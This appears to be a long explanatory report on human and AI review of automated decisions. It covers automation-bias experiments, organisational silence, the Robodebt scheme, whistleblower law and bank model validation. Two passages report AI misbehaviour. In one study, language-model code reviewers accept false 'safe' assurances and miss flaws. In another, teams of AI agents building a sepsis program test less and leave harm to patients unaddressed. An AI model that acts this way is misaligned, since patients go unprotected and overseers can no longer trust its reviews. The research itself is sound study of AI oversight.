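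Some participants, chosen at random, had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They missed more errors, apparently because accepting a figure was less work, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this advantage disappeared in a fuller analysis. An organisation that cares most about missed errors could let reviewers reject an output with one click and have someone else supply the correction.

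A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the task did not shape the answers. However, sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that affected the results.

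Detection depended most on the type of error. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the accounting rules. The experiment had no group working unaided, so it cannot show how much of this is due to automation bias and how much to the difficulty of the task. Either way, an organisation that relies on such a review will catch most wrong digits but miss most misapplied rules.

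### Rejecting correct advice

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. Half of the possible recommendations were wrong.

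In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all trials. For trials where the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated an 8% chance that a cadet would follow it and an 18% chance that a member of the public would.

The 45% figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of the "rejections" must therefore have come from cadets who were right, received advice that agreed with them, and kept their answer.

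In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time. If their first answers in the experiment were equally good, correct advice contradicted them in about 60 trials and they rejected it in about 30, so only about 30 of the 229 recorded rejections were real. Wrong advice contradicted them in about 200 trials, and they accepted it in 20. On this rough estimate, cadets rejected correct advice about half the time and accepted wrong advice about a tenth of the time. The direction of the published result stays the same, but the 45% figure does not measure how often people resist good advice.

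Cadets may have done better than the public because of their training, but they were not randomly assigned to it. The public also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, and got only 52% of the practice rounds right, so they were nearly guessing and had good reason to take advice. The groups still differed after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

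Physicians can also fail to use good advice from AI. Sánchez reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why physicians with access scored so far below GPT-4 alone, but possible reasons include poor prompts and physicians' attachment to their first impressions. Warning these physicians to distrust AI might have lowered their scores.

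### How closely the experiments resemble practice

Researchers plant errors because natural ones are too rare to study with a few dozen participants. Advice was wrong in 30% of the main test cases in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in half of the cases for Qazi's treatment group, and in four of Beck's seven scored tables. Many deployed systems are wrong far less often, so automation bias causes less harm in total. If inexperienced radiologists behaved as in Dratsch's experiment but received wrong suggestions only 2% of the time, they would rate 78.5% of mammograms correctly, slightly below the 79.7% they achieved with correct suggestions.

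In practice, though, reviewers could be less likely to catch each error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has accepted 500 correct outputs in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three figures all correct or all wrong, but three examples may be too few to establish trust. Participants in experiments also know they are being studied, and their mistakes harm nobody.

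Results also depend on the choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for automation bias came from online workers doing unfamiliar tasks or experts doing tasks outside their normal work. Studies that gave experts realistic tasks found weaker effects or none. The mammography experiments, however, found large effects in professionals doing something close to their daily work.

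In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) give a more moderate estimate of automation bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. In about 7% of assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice. Earlier medical studies found rates between 6% and 11%. Some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks anyway, so the AI may not have caused every reversal. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

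### Remedies

Some newer designs warn reviewers when AI output may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

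The trial tested both additions together, so either could account for the gain. The traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion on each case, so it did more than remind them to be careful. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has inserted into otherwise sound advice, but they could share a natural error and so may be less likely to spot it. Before buying such a system, a hospital could test the ratings on mistakes its own model has made.

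Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, on the theory that they let a reviewer find the flaw in bad reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work on 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

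However, GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still had an advantage when they included all the cases and adjusted statistically for correctness.

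Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists catch wrong diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 31% with the plain output. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 80% of the time. Doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early, but here the list seems to have made a wrong answer more persuasive.

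Organisations can also have reviewers record their own answer before they see the system's. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It may also explain why Kahn's participants seldom followed wrong advice, although that experiment had no group that saw the advice first. Recording an answer first takes more time and may lead reviewers to reject more correct advice, since people may defend an answer they have already given. A bank could require it for a random tenth of loan applications, which would also show how often its staff and the model independently reach different answers.

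Systems can also withhold output when their confidence is low, to avoid giving advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding output reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, possibly because clinicians take the absence of a prediction as reassurance. The breast-screening readers may have done the same with an unmarked image. A message such as "not assessed" might help, but it would need testing.

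### Why override counts mislead

Organisations often count how many outputs their reviewers change, because software can record this with almost no effort. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 cases before and after a model update, and change an output only when it is wrong.

| | Errors | Share caught | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| After, if the model improved and reviewers relaxed | 10 | 20% | 2 | 8 |
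| After, if only the reviewers relaxed | 50 | 4% | 2 | 48 |

If the model improved, caught errors fell by 92%, from 25 to 2, while uncaught errors fell by 68%, from 25 to 8. A manager who used the log to measure harm would overstate the improvement. In the last row, the log would be the same even though uncaught errors had nearly doubled.

Sánchez adds that a low override rate may reflect easy cases or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may reflect reviewers who dismiss alerts out of fatigue. The rising acceptance rate at one trust in the simulated NHS trial is just as hard to interpret.

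An override can also leave part of the error in place. Researchers measure how far advice moves a person with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. The AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight of advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.5. This is logged as a human correction of the AI, but the final answer is ten percentage points less accurate than the pathologist's first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did, and that its influence was greater under time pressure.

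### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by placing known errors among their normal cases. Dividing the number of real errors they catch by this rate gives an estimate of the total. In the table, 25 ÷ 0.5 gives 50 errors before the update, and 2 ÷ 0.2 gives 10 if the model improved. The second estimate is very rough because it depends on only two caught errors. Measuring the catch rate precisely also takes many planted errors. Even if reviewers catch 50 of 100, the true rate could be from about 40% to 60%.

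The planted errors must also resemble the real ones. Suppose an organisation plants wrong digits, and its reviewers catch 82% of them, as Beck's participants did. If the reviewers also catch 25 real errors, the organisation will estimate that there were about 30 and that the reviewers missed only 5. But if the real errors are misapplied rules, which reviewers catch 31% of the time, there were about 81, and the reviewers missed 56. Errors taken from past incidents and complaints are probably better test cases than invented ones, though they exclude any kind of error that nobody has noticed yet.

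The experiments with planted errors show that the method can measure how well reviewers catch errors, but they did not test whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert. Lyell and Coiera's finding about varying accuracy gives some reason to think it might. In live work, the organisation has to remove each planted error before anyone acts on it, and should tell staff that such tests take place. A random audit of accepted outputs avoids these difficulties, provided the auditor works out the answer without seeing the system's.

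Catch rates may also decline as reviewers lose practice. Sánchez describes a study in Poland of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found such growths fell from 28.4% in the three months before their clinics adopted AI to 22.4% in the three months after. A change in patients or in the season could explain some of the fall, and no other study in Sánchez's search measured such a loss directly. A hospital that relies on its doctors to notice when the AI fails can check for such a loss by periodically testing them without it.

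### Language models as reviewers

Some organisations use a language model to review the work of another system, which is cheaper than employing people. Liu and Gao tested whether such reviewers also defer to automated tools. They asked models to look for security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. The models also received notes from an analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes were true, some described a missing safety check as present, and some described an existing check as missing. The study covered 16,572 reviews by eleven model configurations from four vendors.

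The language models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False warnings never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. The breast-screening readers showed a similar pattern, as false marks did little harm but missing marks did a great deal. Fatigue and competing tasks cannot explain the effect in the language models.

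Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify helped on one set of functions but not on another. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, the model judged 10 correctly without the analyser's facts, but only five or six when it had to work through those facts as a checklist, because it tended to declare a function safe once it had finished.

Verifying each note separately worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs, one call to the model checked each note against the code, and the reviewing model was then told which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model and by about half as much for a second, though the second gain could have been chance. A company that has one AI agent review another's work could check statements such as "all tests passed" the same way, since a reviewing model is more likely to accept a false assurance than a false alarm.

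## Why staff who notice problems stay silent, and channels for dissent

Many reviewers who catch a wrong output correct the case in front of them and mention it to nobody.

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave the name "organisational silence" to a shared habit of withholding information about problems because speaking up seems useless or risky. They traced it to managers who fear bad news, believe they know best and regard disagreement as unhealthy. These managers keep decisions to themselves and create few ways for staff to report upwards. Staff compare experiences, conclude that speaking up is pointless, and teach new colleagues the same. The managers then hear few objections and assume that everyone agrees.

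Staff speak up more easily when their team has psychological safety, a shared belief that members can admit a mistake or question a decision without being humiliated or punished. In a 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturer, Amy Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety discussed errors and sought feedback more often. This is a correlation, and teams that handle errors well may come to feel safer as a result. Psychological safety also makes counts of reported problems harder to interpret. If one hospital ward reports 20 of its 25 AI errors in a month and another reports 2 of its 40, the first ward's count is ten times higher even though it had fewer errors.

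Even staff who are not afraid to speak up can stay silent because they no longer see a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found seal damage on earlier flights that the design did not allow for. The shuttle came back each time, and they gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. But the 24 safe flights before the disaster were compatible with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. A team whose model has run for months with missing inputs and no complaints has similarly weak evidence that the missing inputs are harmless.

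Competent staff can hide a problem by coping with it. Anita Tucker and Edmondson watched hospital nurses deal with missing supplies and faulty equipment. The nurses usually found what the patient needed, but seldom told anyone who could have prevented the next shortage. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites this research to show that workarounds can restore local performance while preventing the organisation from learning. A clerk who quietly corrects an AI system's categories has the same effect, and managers see fewer signs of trouble when the clerk does it well.

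### Why more witnesses may not help

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. The volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows how this can happen even when everyone wants the problem fixed. Suppose n people notice that a model is failing. Each of them loses L unless at least one speaks up, and each person who speaks up loses a smaller amount, c.

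Let q be the chance that any one witness stays silent. Speaking costs c for certain. Staying silent costs L only if the other n − 1 witnesses also stay silent, which has probability q^(n − 1). In equilibrium the two options cost the same, so c = L × q^(n − 1). Solving for q gives:

chance that nobody speaks = q^n = (c ÷ L)^(n ÷ (n − 1))

The table assumes that speaking costs one fifth of what each person loses when nobody speaks.

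| Witnesses | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The model assumes that all the witnesses have noticed the problem, face the same burden if they speak up, decide at the same time without talking, and behave alike, and that one report is enough. Real colleagues talk to each other, and some find speaking up easier than others do. The game also has equilibria in which one particular person always speaks up and the rest stay silent, so a group can avoid the problem by agreeing in advance who will speak up. Making it easier to speak up also helps. If the burden of speaking up were one twentieth of the loss, the chance that ten witnesses all stayed silent would fall from 17% to 4%.

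In large organisations, one report is often not enough to get a model fixed. Suppose a report has a one in ten chance of succeeding. A lone witness then gains L/10 on average by speaking but loses L/5, and so stays silent. To change that, the organisation would have to reduce what the witness loses by more than half or act on more than one report in five.

Experiments on bystanders support part of this model. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. If people in real groups of one, two and five had acted independently at these rates, the chance that nobody helped would have been 15%, 14% and 16%. Each person was much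 less likely to act in a larger group, but the chance that someone would help would have stayed about the same. An organisation therefore can't assume that a problem will surface just because many people have seen it.

### Teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for diffusion of responsibility among AI agents, which have no jobs or pay to lose. The agents had to build a program that decided whether to treat intensive care patients for sepsis or discharge them. Its goals included catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, so they had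 to decide how far to miss each one.

In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, sensitivity was 59 percentage points lower in programs built by teams than in those built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

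A language model then read the transcripts. In teams using Mythos Preview, agents tested the finished program less often than a single agent did, discovered harm to patients less often, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they discovered it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which could be due to chance.

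Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having agents review each other's work. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised sensitivity by 26 points on average. When the manager agent also wrote a safety specification for the team, the gain was 32 points. This fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which each witness waits for someone else to act because everyone shares the duty.

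On a second task, building a news recommender, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and the three behaviours explained much less of it. All the models came from Anthropic, including the one that labelled the transcripts. That model was given each run's result before it started labelling, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation. Higher sensitivity also meant higher cost, so the single agent's choice was not simply the correct one. Still, the sepsis result suggests that dividing up the work can be enough to produce silence, even without fear of punishment. A company that uses teams of agents can cheaply make one of them responsible for testing the finished product.

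### What people on AI projects feel able to say

In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied what they call "license to critique", meaning how free people feel to raise ethical concerns with their team. Sixteen people in four existing teams, three from companies and one from an activist group, played a card game about what could go wrong with AI products. The researchers then interviewed 15 of them about how these conversations went at work.

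Participants from the companies described unwritten limits on raising concerns. One woman had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now disagreed only about what mattered most to her. Others said that colleagues treated concerns as out of scope, or that engineers dismissed a problem as an edge case that would never happen. A hidden limitation can easily look like an edge case. In the earlier heart failure tool example, people with pacemakers made up 4% of the developer's test patients but 30% of the clinic's.

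Rank mattered as well. One participant would discuss surveillance software on company laptops among peers but not in front of managers. Another, who was not an engineer, doubted her own judgement when an engineer with 20 years at the company disagreed with her. However, members of a team that played with their manager said they spoke freely, so a manager's presence does not always silence people. With 16 participants, all of whom already discussed AI ethics with their teams, the study can identify such pressures but not show how common they are. The study was about ethical objections, and staff may find it easier to report a plain error.

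Information can fail to reach decision-makers even when staff are willing to speak and managers are willing to listen. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a system keeps deleted data for 72 hours. A manager knows who the users are and how the data could harm them, but neither knows what the other knows. The developer may also see the 72 hours as a technical compromise rather than a privacy problem. If the developer does raise it as a privacy problem, colleagues may trust the developer on storage but not on privacy. OpenAI may have given its testers' doubts less weight for a similar reason when it overruled them before a 2025 update to GPT-4o.

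Gogoll concludes that a reporting channel is not enough by itself, because people cannot report a problem they have not recognised. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data, but simple arithmetic supports it. If each of these three obstacles stops half of the relevant observations that reach it, only one in eight reaches the person deciding. A channel that completely removed one obstacle would double that to one in four, and the other three-quarters would still be lost.

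### Concealed use of generative AI

Staff sometimes conceal that they used AI. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who used generative AI in jobs such as law, accounting and software. Some hid their use because older colleagues looked down on it or because their employer had not finished its AI policy. Others took pride in removing signs of AI from their work and saw their ability to do so as proof of expertise. One man who used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet let her believe he was a genius.

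Xia and colleagues found that hiding AI use kept coworkers from learning how to use the tools. They did not measure errors, but hiding AI use probably hides those too. If an employee privately corrects a tool's mistake, nobody counts it. If the employee misses the mistake, the organisation may blame carelessness and not look for the same mistake in other people's work. If a law firm discovers that a tool invents court cases, it cannot recheck the affected documents without knowing who used the tool.

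When people remove the signs that AI wrote a text, their colleagues have one less reason to check it. One participant, who wrote bids for contracts, could often tell when colleagues had pasted in an answer from ChatGPT, and she challenged them. She could not have done so if they had reworded it well.

Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers about their use of generative AI. The interviews took place in the winter of 2024–25, so habits may have changed. The researchers also left out people whose employers banned the tools, who have the most reason to hide their use.

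An employer could require disclosure, but Xia and colleagues also cite research showing that people who admit to using AI seem less credible and trustworthy. If a rule ignores this penalty, many staff will probably falsely deny using AI. Employers may do better to approve particular tools, log their use automatically, and ask staff for examples of the tools' mistakes. Li and Zhao warn that permanent records of failures can make people less candid if they identify those involved, so a shared list of mistakes could leave out names. No study described here has tested these measures.

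### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a rule-based system that ran normally for years while producing wrong results. It applied a fixed formula and had no trained model that could drift. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, later traced who had doubted the scheme and what happened to their doubts.

The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid welfare benefits through its agency Centrelink, ran the scheme from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, a report by the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC). The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not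 under-reported their income or repay some of the benefits.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job, claimed benefits for the other half, and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Their annual income of $26,000 averaged $1,000 a fortnight, so the formula would show $13,000 of undeclared income where there was none. The formula would give the right answer for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. The letters looked the same whether the calculation was right or wrong.

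Before Robodebt, DHS used such mismatches only as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and contacted employers when necessary, according to the Royal Commission's report, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023). Under Robodebt, DHS could demand money based on the tax data alone.

In 2014, before the robodebt scheme began, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at DHS, was concerned that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. Her colleague Jason Ryman, a director, agreed but felt under pressure to move quickly (Macdonald 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

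The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, took legal advice in November 2014 and was told that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the legal magazine LSJ. A former DSS director later testified that the advice was as definitive as any he had seen. But a DSS lawyer who reviewed the records found no evidence that DSS had shared it with DHS before the scheme began, the broadcaster SBS reported. DHS sought legal advice three times in 2015 without asking directly whether averaging was lawful.

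The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, knew that DSS considered averaging unlawful. In March 2015 the proposal went to a Cabinet committee as one of 51 from the social services portfolio. It did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle, and the committee approved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the proposal.

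By the end of 2016, the scheme faced heavy public criticism. In January 2017 Gladman, an in-house government lawyer, told a superior that the arguments for averaging were "weak" and urged the department to consult the Australian Government Solicitor, according to InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023). That month Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, met staff of the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Royal Commission found that she did not tell them about the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman later received that advice, along with a more favourable one from 2017 and a false explanation that the scheme had changed between the two. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

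In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a Centrelink worker, wrote directly to Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, alleging that the agency was effectively "stealing" from its customers. The Royal Commission found that Campbell repeatedly showed no interest in hearing about problems, according to The Northern Daily Leader. The public service commissioner later found that she had not responded adequately to whistleblowers and had created a culture that prevented scrutiny, according to The New Daily (2024). The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

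In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November, five years after the first legal advice, the government stopped raising debts solely from averages. It later cancelled the debts that rested on averaging and repaid the money. Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Royal Commission's finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

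Fear was part of the explanation. A later inquiry into officials' conduct found, according to SBS, that intimidating leaders had made staff feel unable to raise risks and that people often regarded criticism as a delay. But Collins, the DSS lawyers, Gladman and Taylor all expressed their doubts, and the people they told took them no further. Encouraging junior staff to speak up would not have fixed that. *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt* (Mulgan, 2024) places much of the blame on the heads of legal divisions who did not pass on their staff's concerns.

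The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends several duties for people who receive a warning. Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department would have to obtain a final version or record why it had decided not to. Proposals to Cabinet would have to include any legal advice on whether they required a change in the law. Departments would have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, and managers would need a process for reviewing and answering feedback from frontline staff.

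The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the government has implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. It considers them sufficient to prevent similar misconduct, though only a future dispute can test that. Inquiries held after a disaster concentrate on the warnings that proved right. In 2015 the same officials may also have received warnings that proved wrong, which would have made the right ones harder to recognise.

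A hospital or bank can apply the same idea to its AI systems by keeping a register of doubts. Each entry would name a person who must answer it by a set deadline, and whoever renews the system's approval would see all the unanswered entries.

### Channels that require an answer

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that try to resolve it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a resolution channel called the Differing Professional Opinions process, in which a panel of three reviews an employee's case. The panel members should understand the technical issue and, ideally, work outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can remain anonymous by having a surrogate present the case, and can appeal against the decision.

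Such a panel could have considered Taylor's complaint without leaving the decision to the head of the department she was criticising. The process also suits disputes about AI systems, which often depend on technical evidence. But Hastings-Woodhouse gives no figures for how often employees use it or how often it changes a decision. Fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels. Most agencies formally prohibit retaliation, but people who used the channels have occasionally faced it. The US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints from federal employees, says it is "untested" whether the law protects people who use these channels.

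Anonymous reporting lines make speaking up less risky, and there is better evidence that people use them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed reports to the internal lines of American public companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. A more open culture may explain both the higher number of reports and the better outcomes. Most of the reports concerned ordinary workplace misconduct, so the study does not show that anyone would use such a line to report a failing model. Anonymity gives little protection when only a few people could have known the facts, and an investigator may have no way to ask an anonymous reporter for details.

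People who report problems outside their organisation risk retaliation. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases in which a named employee had exposed the fraud, the employee reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. The risk from an ordinary report is lower, because the sample leaves out complaints that companies settled quietly. Questioning a model's accuracy also threatens fewer careers than alleging fraud.

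Some workplaces let staff stop the work first and explain afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how anyone on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to halt it when they suspect a defect. A hospital could let any ward switch off an AI tool for an hour while someone checks it, and require someone more senior to approve a longer pause. Michigan Medicine came close to this in April 2020, when it paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained about how many there were.

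Many reports to these channels will be unfounded, but a channel can still be useful if most of its reports are wrong. Suppose checking a report costs $5,000 and an undetected failure costs $200,000. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the report has more than a 2.5% chance of being right. If only one report in 20 is right, the organisation spends $100,000 on checks to avoid a loss of $200,000. A manager who judged the channel by its share of confirmed reports would probably close it. Unfounded reports do more damage when they accuse a person, so it helps to keep reports about a system's behaviour separate from complaints about colleagues.

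### Whistleblower law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules, including duties to report incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported a monthly update.

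California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Most silent failures do harm one case at a time. A nurse who discovers that a sepsis model misses patients would have to rely on the state's other whistleblower laws, because SB 53 does not apply to hospitals that merely use AI.

Proving such a danger can also be difficult, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out about an older federal law for government contractors, which requires "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Experts disagree widely about AI risks, so an employee may not be able to meet that standard before harm occurs. One proposal would instead protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking would make a catastrophe less likely.

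The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers many more workplaces. Organisations with 50 or more workers must generally have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. People who report are protected if they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true, even if it proves wrong. Those who knowingly make false reports face penalties. An employer that punishes someone after a report must prove that it had another reason. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

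The EU Whistleblower Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety and data protection. A model can be inaccurate without breaking any of those laws, and an employee may not know whether it breaks one. Little public evidence exists so far on how often staff have used the directive or California's SB 53 to report AI failures.

Both laws limit an employer's power to enforce silence by contract. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports. The EU directive protects people from liability for breaking a duty of confidentiality if they reasonably believed this was necessary to reveal a breach, but it leaves national rules on lawyer–client confidentiality in place. In Robodebt, the strongest early evidence against the scheme was legal advice. A government lawyer in the EU who found similar advice might still have no right to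 disclose it.

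## Independent challenge of models before and after release

Some organisations employ people to look for a model's faults, because waiting for staff to volunteer doubts would miss many of them. Banks have the most developed system for this, called model risk management. Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. Even an accurate model carries this risk, because someone may use its output for an unsuitable purpose.

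The system depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, the independence to report it and the standing to force a change. American regulators set out the idea in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps the same basic steps.

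### One credit model, step by step

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the chance that an applicant for a car loan will default within a year. The bank makes 10,000 such loans, worth $200 million in total. The figures in this example are invented.

The bank first enters the model in an inventory of the models it uses or is developing, recording its owner, purpose, inputs and known weaknesses. The inventory can also reveal shared risks. If the car loan and credit card models both use income estimates from one vendor, a fault in those estimates would damage both, and someone reviewing each model separately could miss the connection.

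The bank then ranks its models by materiality, which combines exposure (how much depends on the output) with purpose. The car loan model ranks high. A model used to choose which customers receive a brochure ranks low, and the bank may only track its performance and check that nobody has started using it for something more important. Ranking matters because reviewers are scarce. A team that can complete 60 full validations a year could validate each of 300 models every five years. If it validated the 30 most material models every year, it could validate each of the other 270 only once every nine years.

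Validation is the main review and normally comes before first use. Reviewers first assess conceptual soundness, meaning the model's design, assumptions and data. For the car loan model, a reviewer might notice that every applicant in the training data had shown a payslip, whereas the bank now also accepts incomes that applicants type into a web form. The reviewer can spot this possible hidden limitation before any loan goes bad.

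Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. After a year, the car loans look like this:

| Predicted risk | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1%) | 6,000 | 60 | 57 |
| Medium (4%) | 3,000 | 120 | 126 |
| High (12%) | 1,000 | 120 | 171 |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 354 |

If the model were right about the high-risk group, then allowing for chance, about 100 to 140 of its 1,000 borrowers would usually default. Because 171 did, the reviewer splits the group by how borrowers reported their income. Of the 700 who showed payslips, 84 defaulted, or 12%, as the model predicted. Of the 300 who typed in their incomes, 87 defaulted, or 29%. Testing the model on older loans before release would not have revealed the problem, because all of those borrowers had shown payslips.

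Between validations, the bank monitors the model with statistics such as the share of missing inputs. It could also track the share of applicants with unverified incomes and decide in advance what level will trigger a review.

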